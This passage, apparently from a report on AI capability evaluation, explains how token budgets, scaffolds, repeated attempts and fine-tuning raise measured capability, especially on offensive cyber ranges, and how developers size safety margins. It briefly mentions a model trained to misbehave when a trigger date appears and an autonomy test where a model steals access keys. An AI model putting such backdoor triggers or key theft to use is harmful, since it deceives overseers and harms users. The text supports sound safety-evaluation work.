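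The estimate should not count gains from learning the answers to the test. Redwood Research warns that a model trained directly on a task may simply learn the skill from that training, and thinks even GPT-2 could learn to misbehave whenever a particular date appears in its prompt. Someone trying to break into a particular program has no worked solution to train on, so the final measurement still needs held-out tasks, and the training data should contain only what the actor could get. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so their result is a generous estimate for a novice and a less generous one for a trained biologist.

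The distinction between drawing out an ability and teaching one remains useful for describing the risk. If ten examples are enough, almost anyone with the weights can get the ability, and nearly all of it was already in the model. If it takes thousands of expert examples and a large budget, fewer people can do it, and they might do about as well starting from another open model. Evaluators can show where a model falls between these cases by reporting its score after a handful of examples, a few hundred, and the full budget, instead of only the last.

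## Choosing how much computation to allow per task

A user who can't retrain a model can still allow it more computation on each task. The usual measure is the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write while attempting one task. An agent rereads its record of the work at every step, so a long run can use tens of millions of tokens.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 attempted security exercises with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of these six on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. From the limited runs alone, the sixth exercise would have seemed to be at the edge of the model's ability.

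### Why the ceiling is a curve

A run that stops at its token limit shows only that the model had not succeeded yet. The most a model can do therefore depends on the budget, and testers can plot the maximum for each budget as a curve. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money, time or tokens the user spends.

One set of long runs is enough to plot success rate against token budget, up to the limit set for those runs. If a run succeeded after 8 million tokens, it counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this kind of replay because it compares the same model on the same runs. Replay can't extend the curve past the limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain from a larger budget on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but its runs had a low limit, so the result is very weak evidence about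 what more tokens would do.

Some runs that hit the limit would have failed anyway. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn a language model's abilities into programs that need little computation, and 21 of 60 runs reached their limit of 5 million tokens. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without enforcing the limit, the number of programs that did clearly worse than the language model itself fell only from 48 to 47 out of 60. The agents still saw the old budget in their instructions and may have planned around it, but most of the 21 runs had probably failed for other reasons. Only a rerun with a larger budget can show whether the limit caused a failure.

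### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more computation than published tests usually allow. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task in five benchmarks five times under each of two conditions. Including AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, the paper covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

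The researchers combined three simple methods. They raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks and allowed 50 or 100 million on the cyber tests. They used context compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a long record, as in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 runs. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if it judged three or more answers in a row to be the same.

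In one condition the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed saving the answer. The table pools both conditions and gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and tested limit (tokens) | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from submitting again | Gain from ten short runs over one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
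| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains overlap, since a larger budget partly helps by paying for more submissions, so they can't be added.

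TerminalBench gained little from the larger limit mainly because the limit hardly grew. The limit rose from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, which is about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the 1.3-point gain corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase. The rate is about 12 for FrontierMath, about 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and about 0.1 for HealthBench. Given the spread in the results, the TerminalBench rate could be anywhere from 2 to 16.

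The starting point also explains why the gains sound larger in AISI's own summary. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that allowing up to 5 million tokens improved it by about 22% on academic questions. One million tokens is near the low end of what published software tests allow, while the table starts from the high end. AISI doesn't specify in the summary whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. The 22% is probably relative, because the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was only 11.9 points over a wider range of budgets.

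Further submissions raised scores on every benchmark. Telling the model whether its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even in runs without feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

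Splitting the budget among ten runs helped a lot on questions that need no tools. On tasks where the model works in a computer environment, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, because short runs ended before they made much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

### Cyber tasks and a simulated network

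The evidence for continued gains is strongest in hacking, where a model can check its own work. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per task. About 8% of the tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the study, found continued gains on its own tasks with up to 1,000 steps per run. Before November 2025, many models soon stopped improving as budgets grew, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

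AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

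Newer models also did better with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues later applied a formal test for plateaus to five models on the company network. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had plateaued at a low level of performance, and a version of Claude Mythos Preview had plateaued at a high one. The claim of no plateau is therefore true of the overall pattern in the first study, but not of every model tested since. AISI still thinks that performance on its ranges would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

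### Reading the curve

Testers usually draw these curves with the budget on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means that every tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points. A straight line doesn't show where the score will level off, though a success rate can't pass 100%. If the curve is still rising at the largest one tested, the last score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget.

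A plateau is better evidence of a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

*growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2*

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising.

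A few runs can change the result of this test. On the 71 short cyber exercises, five attempts each make 355 runs, so a model counts as still improving if two more runs succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. All ten models passed, which is convincing evidence for the group but much weaker evidence for any one model. On the company network, a single extra step in one of five runs is enough to pass. Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because none of its runs completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Testers should therefore put a confidence interval on the growth rate before calling a curve flat.

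A flat curve can also come from the test procedure. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving early, but almost every run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, with most of its tokens unused. Splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs raised the share of good answers from 50% to 78%. Single long runs did plateau, but the model could do better with the same budget.

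*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued in longer runs across ten leading models. But it did not test methods that compress the record, which allowed AISI's runs to continue. It also found that extra attempts helped less than they could have because models were poor at picking out their own correct answers, a limit that doesn't apply to a user with a reliable checker.

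MIRI also argues that performance stops rising past a certain number of tokens. Its chart of many models shows the average of the ten best at each level of token use. Those ten differ from level to level, so a flat average doesn't show that an individual model would gain nothing from a larger token budget.

A straight line may bend later, and the best evidence that it does comes from Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster, where solutions get a quality score and there is no pass mark. They then compared each agent's best solution at every budget and converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

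Keeping the best of several independent attempts provides a fixed reference on this scale. If one person keeps the best of *n* attempts and another the best of *m*, the best of all *n + m* is equally likely to be any of them. The first person therefore wins with probability *n/(n + m)*, or odds of *n* to *m*. Odds of ten to one equal 400 Elo points, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points.

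The agents beat this rate at first. When Liu and colleagues pooled the tasks, all four agents fell below it at the largest budgets, so starting over would have been better than continuing. These results are quality ratings, and a success rate on security exercises might behave differently. Still, they are a good reason not to extend a straight line across several tenfold increases in budget.

### Extrapolating one tenfold increase and pricing it

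AISI illustrates the effect with a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The increase is 25 points over 1.4 tenfold increases, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. If the line stays straight,

*success rate = 30 + 18 × log₁₀(budget / 50 million)*

and the prediction for 500 million tokens is 48%.

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The average includes runs that ended early, so a long attempt on a hard task may cost closer to the maximum. The next table shows the cost of 50 attempts on one target, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the token limit. The sample specification allowed that many attempts and gave five programmers three months and $50,000.

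| Budget per attempt | Predicted success per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 30% (AISI's illustration) | $10 to $60 | $500 to $3,000 |
| 500 million tokens | 48% | $100 to $600 | $5,000 to $30,000 |
| 5 billion tokens | 66% | $1,000 to $6,000 | $50,000 to $300,000 |

The programmers can afford 500 million tokens per attempt even at the higher price, so an estimate for them should allow at least that many. At 5 billion tokens per attempt, 50 attempts would use up their whole budget even at the lower price. They could still make a few attempts, so 5 billion is not ruled out if one success is worth $50,000 to them.

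Time also limits how much computation a task can use, because the steps of a single run happen one after another. A run with ten times the tokens takes roughly ten times as long. If 50 million tokens took a day, 5 billion would take about 100 days.

The programmers would also compare the model with hiring someone. METR draws AI agents' scores as flattening more than humans' scores as spending rises, and it thinks this pattern fits most tasks today. At some budget, hiring a person becomes the cheaper way to make further progress, so an actor who can find someone suitable has little reason to buy more tokens.

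The 48% is the average chance of success per attempt across a set of tasks. Under the specification, a task counts as solved if any of 50 attempts works. The share of tasks solved under that rule will be higher than 48%, so testers need a curve that uses the same rule.

Two points can't show whether a trend is linear, so an extrapolation needs results at several budgets. Testers can check their method by fitting a line to the results up to 5 million tokens and seeing whether it predicts the score measured at 50 million. If the prediction is too high, the curve is already flattening. A cautious estimate would still use the straight line and give the measured 30% as the lower bound.

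Running the larger test is often better. Five attempts at each of 24 held-out tasks make 120 runs, which would cost $12,000 to $72,000 at 500 million tokens per run. A developer can easily afford that, but an academic group may not be able to. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. It saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs in trials on public benchmarks, but AISI expects smaller savings in tests with few planned repeats, as is usual for expensive tests. The tool requires more data when successes are very rare, because one rare success may be the most important finding of a safety test.

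### Spending the same budget in different ways

The curve also depends on how the user divides the budget. In a shape-packing task from Liu and colleagues, the agent's rate of progress fell below the rate for independent attempts at about 38 million tokens. They predicted that dividing 100 million tokens into three sessions would work best, and it did best of the six divisions they tried. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. Ten short sessions did even worse than one long one. The best session length was specific to the task, and the benchmark's average curve did not predict it.

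Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve an open model on hacking-competition exercises with a small, fixed amount of computation. Less than $36 of computing time raised performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt, based on what had gone wrong. This worked better than repeating the attempt with the same instructions and needed only one extra step per attempt.

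A score from simple repetition can therefore be well below the maximum for the same money. The advantage exists only where the attacker can start afresh, which isn't possible if, for example, the system locks an account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. Their model was small by current standards and their main test had only 36 exercises, so their advice is more useful now than the exact gain they measured.

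Irregular suggests comparing budgets by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high, because very short runs rarely succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It later rises again, as more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success may be far below the budget at which the model can do the most.

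Cost per success misleads if the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. In the example above, a run with 2 million tokens would cost about $0.40, so a 5% success rate means $8 per success. The figure rises to $33 at 50 million tokens and about $210 at 500 million. The short runs look best, probably because their few successes are on the easiest tasks. An attacker with one hard target can't switch to an easier one, so testers should calculate cost per success separately for tasks of similar difficulty.

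### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

Newer models can finish longer tasks, and longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. This held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. No model completed AISI's company network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed token limit therefore rules out the hardest tasks first, which lowers a newer model's score but not the score of an older model that would fail those tasks anyway.

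McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and from greater reliability, not from using fewer tokens. Part of it appears only at large budgets, so a small fixed budget would miss that part.

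A larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimates time horizons as METR does, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest exercise in the suite takes 12 hours and several models already solve nearly everything in it. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million, so the choice of budget affects any forecast built on the trend.

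However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. On some benchmarks they also gain less from submitting again, because their first answer is more often right. On HealthBench, the larger budget made almost no difference to any generation of models.

A low fixed limit is still useful for comparing models over time, which is why AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token test, but it shouldn't be the basis for a ceiling. AISI now tests at several budgets and looks for the smallest one beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies' safety frameworks should also use curves of performance against computation. Many published scores can't be corrected even roughly for their token limits, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues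 checked gave no limit.

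## Adding a margin for enhancements not tried or not yet invented

Even with the best stack a team could build and the largest token budget available to it, a score is only a lower bound on what the model could do. The team may have missed a technique that already exists, and people will invent others while the model is in use. METR notes that the developer may keep improving the model before its next evaluation, and that outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they have stolen the weights. A *safety margin* is an allowance for these improvements. The developer acts as if the model were dangerous once its score comes within the margin of the danger threshold.

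There are four main ways to size a margin.

| Margin | How to apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of effective compute | Treat the model as if it had several times more training compute | The same factor is worth very different amounts on different tasks |
| A lower pass mark | Set the trigger well below the score that would be dangerous | Nothing connects the mark to the size of future gains |
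| A time allowance | Forecast the gains between now and the next test | Past trends may not continue |
| A further team's gain | Let another team try to raise the score, and add what it gains | The other team has only today's methods |

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the term for the increase in scale needed to match a given performance without any innovation. If new methods make training twice as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵.

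### Anthropic's 2023 rules and what replaced them

Anthropic (2023) combined the first three kinds of margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when a model would need stricter safeguards. The company aimed to make its tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It promised to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

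Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and danger begins at 6. A model that falls just short of the trigger can grow to almost 4 units before the next compute-based test, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for untried enhancements. That is small compared with the 5- to 30-fold gains that Davidson and colleagues reported for single enhancements, although Anthropic's tests were supposed to include the best techniques it already knew. If the model has finished training, the full factor of 6 remains.

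Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text. A better scaffold doesn't affect text prediction, so the tests run every three months would have to detect that kind of improvement.

Anthropic set a lower pass mark for tests of whether a model could act on its own, such as by building a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. The model reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

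The ten-attempt rule does not set a sharp threshold. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing a task within ten attempts. Anthropic listed five example tasks, so passing half of them means passing at least three. A model with a 10% success rate on all five would do so about 77% of the time. Anthropic didn't explain why half the tasks should correspond to a sixth of the dangerous level of compute. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy think tank IAPS, objects that the rule is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

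In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the factor of 6 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer. Under the new rules, Anthropic was to match the elicitation effort expected of adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect scores. It also let six months of enhancements accumulate between full assessments, up from three, because frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones. Since February 2026, it has made its case in regular risk reports, with no fixed numerical margin.

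An informal estimate can account for new methods that a fixed factor leaves out. But an outsider can check much more easily whether a developer has kept to a factor of 6 than whether it has quietly shrunk an informal margin.

### What METR gained with further work

In 2024, METR measured how much a model gains from further elicitation after its developer has already improved it. It tested agents on 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, cloning a simple web game, answering science questions with a browser and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had stopped rising.

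The experiment compared versions of GPT-4 from before and after OpenAI's post-training, all in the same simple scaffold with a command line and Python. METR then kept the June 2023 version fixed and improved the scaffold by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and finally having the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

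| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same model with METR's tools and choice among actions | 38% (±6) |

METR puts OpenAI's contribution at 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The further 8 points were not statistically significant. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it. It also tentatively concluded that large further gains are not easy after competent fine-tuning of this kind, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

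METR gives two reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would separate these agents, and kept some families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved some of their tasks. This probably exaggerates the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, which could probably have done better with better prompts.

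It gives four reasons why they might be too low:

- The tasks were not focused on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI may have done less to improve those, which would leave more easy gains.
- METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which is more limited than having the weights.
- It left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations.
- It put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better with equal work. The jump between the two models would then be smaller, and the gains from elicitation would look larger beside it.

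The third reason matters most for a margin, because a determined attacker would try the obvious techniques. The tasks are also a weak guide to particular dangers, because only two were hacking exercises and about 60% of the score came from general questions and reasoning.

A developer shouldn't treat METR's non-significant 8-point gain as zero. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain could plausibly be as high as 16 points, and a cautious margin would use that figure. GPT-4 took roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, so a 26-point gain is very roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. On that scale, 8 points correspond to a factor of 10^(8/26), or about 2, and 16 points to a factor of about 4. A sixfold buffer would have covered METR's extra work, but not OpenAI's post-training if someone had tested only the raw model.

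### SaferAI's forecast

Setting a time allowance requires an estimate of the rate of improvement. In work for SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate this rate. They listed published techniques from May 2020 to October 2023 by date, estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each on an average task, and kept a running total.

Within each category, they discounted new techniques that resembled earlier ones. For example, they gave tools a total gain of 9 before Toolformer, and gave Toolformer a gain of 7 on its own. They judged that it overlapped heavily with the earlier techniques and raised its gain to the power 0.3, so the total became 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. They then combined the five categories with the discount *M* and fitted a line to the totals over time.

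The line rises by a factor of 10 a year when *M* is 0.6, and by a factor of 4 to 40 with other values that they consider defensible. These rates allow a compute factor to be compared with a time allowance. A buffer of 6 would last about nine months at the central rate, sixteen months at the lowest and six months at the highest. The factor of 1.5 left after a fourfold increase in training would last about two months at the central rate, less than the three months between Anthropic's early tests.

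Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the rate too seriously. Newer techniques often use more computation per answer, so part of the trend is extra spending, but the list also leaves out scaffolds that have no measurable gain. They expected these errors to roughly cancel, which is a guess. The trend also comes from methods tested on successive generations of models. A margin applies to one fixed model, and returns from new enhancements to it probably diminish sooner.

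They also counted a technique as an enhancement only if it took at most 10% of the original training compute to develop and at most 100 times the original compute to run. By that definition, the reasoning training of models such as DeepSeek-R1 uses too much compute to count.

Their main conclusion was that someone should run experiments on combinations. They had assumed that LATS, an agent scaffold that explores several actions, simply replaced ReAct, an earlier scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions. But on HotpotQA the two had a combined gain of about 1,848, against the 1,600 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In measured scores, ReAct added 9 points, LATS 39 and both together 49, only one point more than the sum. Still, the gains were much closer to independent than they had expected, which suggests that their discounts may have been too heavy.

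The proposed experiments would run every combination of enhancements on a fixed set of models and benchmarks, which would also let forecasters work directly with scores. The proposal recommends using scores for forecasts over long periods, because the equivalent amount of training compute becomes less well defined as the gain grows.

### Four margins applied to one score

Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of dangerous tasks, and its developer considers a score of 60% dangerous and wants to know whether the model will stay below that for the next six months. The answer depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, so the table uses both the 10 points from the earlier worked example and the 26 points implied by METR's experiment.

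| Margin | Adjusted score at 10 points per tenfold | Adjusted score at 26 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 6 in effective compute | 48% | 60% |
| Six months at SaferAI's central rate | 45% | 53% |
| METR's measured gain (8 points) | 48% | 48% |
| Upper end of METR's gain (16 points) | 56% | 56% |

If the threshold were lowered to half the danger level, it would be 30%, and the model would already have failed. The same score can therefore count as safe or dangerous depending on the margin and the slope. A developer should choose both before seeing the result, or it will be tempted to pick the combination that lets it release the model.

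METR's proposed 2024 protocol avoids much of this by setting a very low threshold. It gives each model a time horizon. If the horizon is below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using the model, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. This was a reasonable starting point at the time, but the best current models are far above one hour, so developers now need a more precise margin or some other argument for safety.

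### Counting the same gain twice

A margin for a model that nobody has trained yet also has to cover growth in training compute and better training methods. Multiplying a yearly growth factor for each is a questionable way to estimate it. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives best guesses of 4.5 times a year for compute and 6.3 for software. With SaferAI's factor of 10 for enhancements, the product is about 284 times a year.

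Combining an enhancement factor with a separate estimate of software progress probably counts many enhancements twice. Researchers often estimate software progress by comparing the benchmark scores of finished models, which developers have already fine-tuned and trained to reason step by step. The right total depends on how much of the enhancement factor the software estimate already includes.

| Share of enhancement gains already in the software figure | Yearly total | Total after two years |
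|---|---|---|
| None | 284 | 80,000 |
| Half (on a logarithmic scale) | 90 | 8,000 |
| All | 28 | 800 |

After two years, the highest total is a hundred times the lowest. Each factor has to be a gain measured with the others already in place, as when combining enhancements. Software estimates based only on how well models predict text contain less overlap, because they mostly leave out gains from prompts and scaffolds. But published estimates vary by method, from about 2.5 times a year on some measures to more than 10 times in mathematics and coding, so a forecaster can easily combine incompatible figures.

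For a model that already exists, the margin should include only the enhancement factor, because its main training run is over and later growth in training compute doesn't make it more capable. Better training methods matter only if people can use them to fine-tune the model.

The compute and software factors can also depend on each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats investment in compute as a source of better algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments. Suppose growth in compute slows from 4.5 to 2 times a year. If software progress continues at 6.3 times a year, the total is 2 × 6.3, or about 13. If software slows in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, its factor falls to about 2.3 and the total to less than 5. Forecasters who keep the software factor fixed would overestimate progress during a slowdown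 and could underestimate it during a boom.

### Jumps that a trend misses

Overlap between enhancements makes a forecast too high, while a new tool or a strong synergy can make it far too low. Suppose a task has three steps, and the third needs access to a system that the model can't use. The model gets each of the first two steps right 80% of the time and the third 2% of the time, by luck, so it completes 1.3% of tasks. Over two years, developers raise its success rate on each of the first two steps to 95%, and it completes 1.8% of tasks. A trend line through those scores would predict almost no progress. Then someone connects the model to the system, its success rate on the third step rises to 90%, and it completes 81% of tasks.

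Lifland and colleagues give a similar example. A future GPT-6 without internet access would probably have great trouble beating GPT-4 with access at tasks that involve acting on the internet. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined in such cases, so a margin expressed in compute can't cover them.

Reasoning training caused a jump across many tasks at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of progress. The statistical model that fitted best had separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a trend two to three times as fast afterwards. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the best models scored below 2% when it came out. OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%, partly by using far more computation per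 question.

A time allowance based on the trend before reasoning models would have been too small to cover someone who could apply the new training to an older model. A list of events that trigger a new test is probably better protection against such a jump. Those events could include a model gaining access to laboratory equipment, or the appearance of a training method that works on published weights. Open Philanthropy lists as an open research problem which advances should trigger a new evaluation and how to recognise them.

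### Buffers in compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible systemic risk and requires its developer to notify the European Commission and evaluate the model. A regulator could add a margin to such a rule by dividing the threshold by the gain it expects from enhancements. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that gain as equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, which would lower the European threshold to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²³.

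The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover many harmless models. A threshold of 5 × 10²³ is less than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Heim and Koessler note that as training becomes cheaper and more efficient, even a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers. They argue that regulators should raise the threshold if the models above it turn out to pose little risk. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a more capable model with the same compute.

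The AI Act suggests instead counting the compute spent on enhancements towards the total. Heim and Koessler oppose this because the regularities that link compute to performance concern the main training run, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. They also argue that repeated measurement would be impractical, since other companies fine-tune the same model many times. The point about fine-tuning's small share has weakened since 2024, because reasoning training can now use as much compute as the main run. Even then, counting it only doubles the total, while the gain may be about tenfold, and a good scaffold needs no training compute.

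Effective compute would be a better measure in principle, but Heim and Koessler think it is much harder to measure than training compute, and a regulator needs a number early in a model's development. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, with capability tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs. A rough buffer makes sense for a filter, because a harmless model that gets caught mostly just needs some extra testing and paperwork. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a developer may release a model, since a factor of 10 might mean 5 points on one dangerous task and 30 on another.

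### Checking old margins

A developer can check whether a margin was large enough by retesting the model a year or two later with the best new enhancements and seeing whether its score stays within the margin. No developer seems to have published such a check.

In 2024 Anthropic decided that the capabilities described in its 2023 threshold for models that act on their own would not require the stricter safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further investigation. This suggests that the old threshold was too cautious, but it isn't evidence about the size of the margin, because Anthropic changed its view of the danger and did not measure how far an old model had improved.

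Other tests suggest that margins of the usual size can be too small. Glazunov and Brand raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by as much as 46 points, more than twice the largest margin in the example above, by adding one sentence to its prompt. This is only one case, and nobody had set a safety margin for that model, but the gain came after fairly thorough elicitation.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to review past changes in safeguards and some past deployment decisions, but not to retest old models to check its old estimates. A developer could do this with fairly little effort, since it still has the weights and needs only to run its newest scaffolds on them. Outsiders could do the same for models with published weights. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is a good candidate because the August 2025 scores provide a baseline.

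## Judging a capability claim in a risk decision

Developers often have to argue that a model they want to release cannot do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. A regulator or customer can't rerun the tests behind that last claim, so they have to judge it from the evidence OpenAI publishes.

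### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One genuine success shows that a model has a capability, and the remaining questions are how often it succeeds and at what cost. Ruling a capability out requires an upper bound on what the model can do, and failed attempts provide one only if there are very many of them.

Suppose a model fails at one task 60 times in a row. Its success rate is probably below 5%, because a model with a 5% rate would fail all 60 attempts less than one time in twenty. But a user who can make 50 attempts at a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this user's chance is less than one in ten, testers would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.2%, which takes about 1,400 failures in a row. Even then, the result would cover only one task and one configuration.

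Testers therefore often can't say whether a model has a capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's scheme. Another developer with the same test results might have written that it had found no evidence of critical capabilities. Both statements could be true, but the second could be misread as an upper limit on what the model can do.

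### What developers have promised about elicitation

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tries to measure what its assumed adversary could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, uses the best scaffolds available, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI combines tests that it can run often with slower "deep dives", but the commentary notes that the framework gives no details of the tests themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published some of the missing detail by reporting results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

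Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, relies on early-warning tests with an alert score that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. The company gives the model scaffolding and other aids so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build with it. It may test more often or change the alert score if models improve too quickly for its safety buffer.

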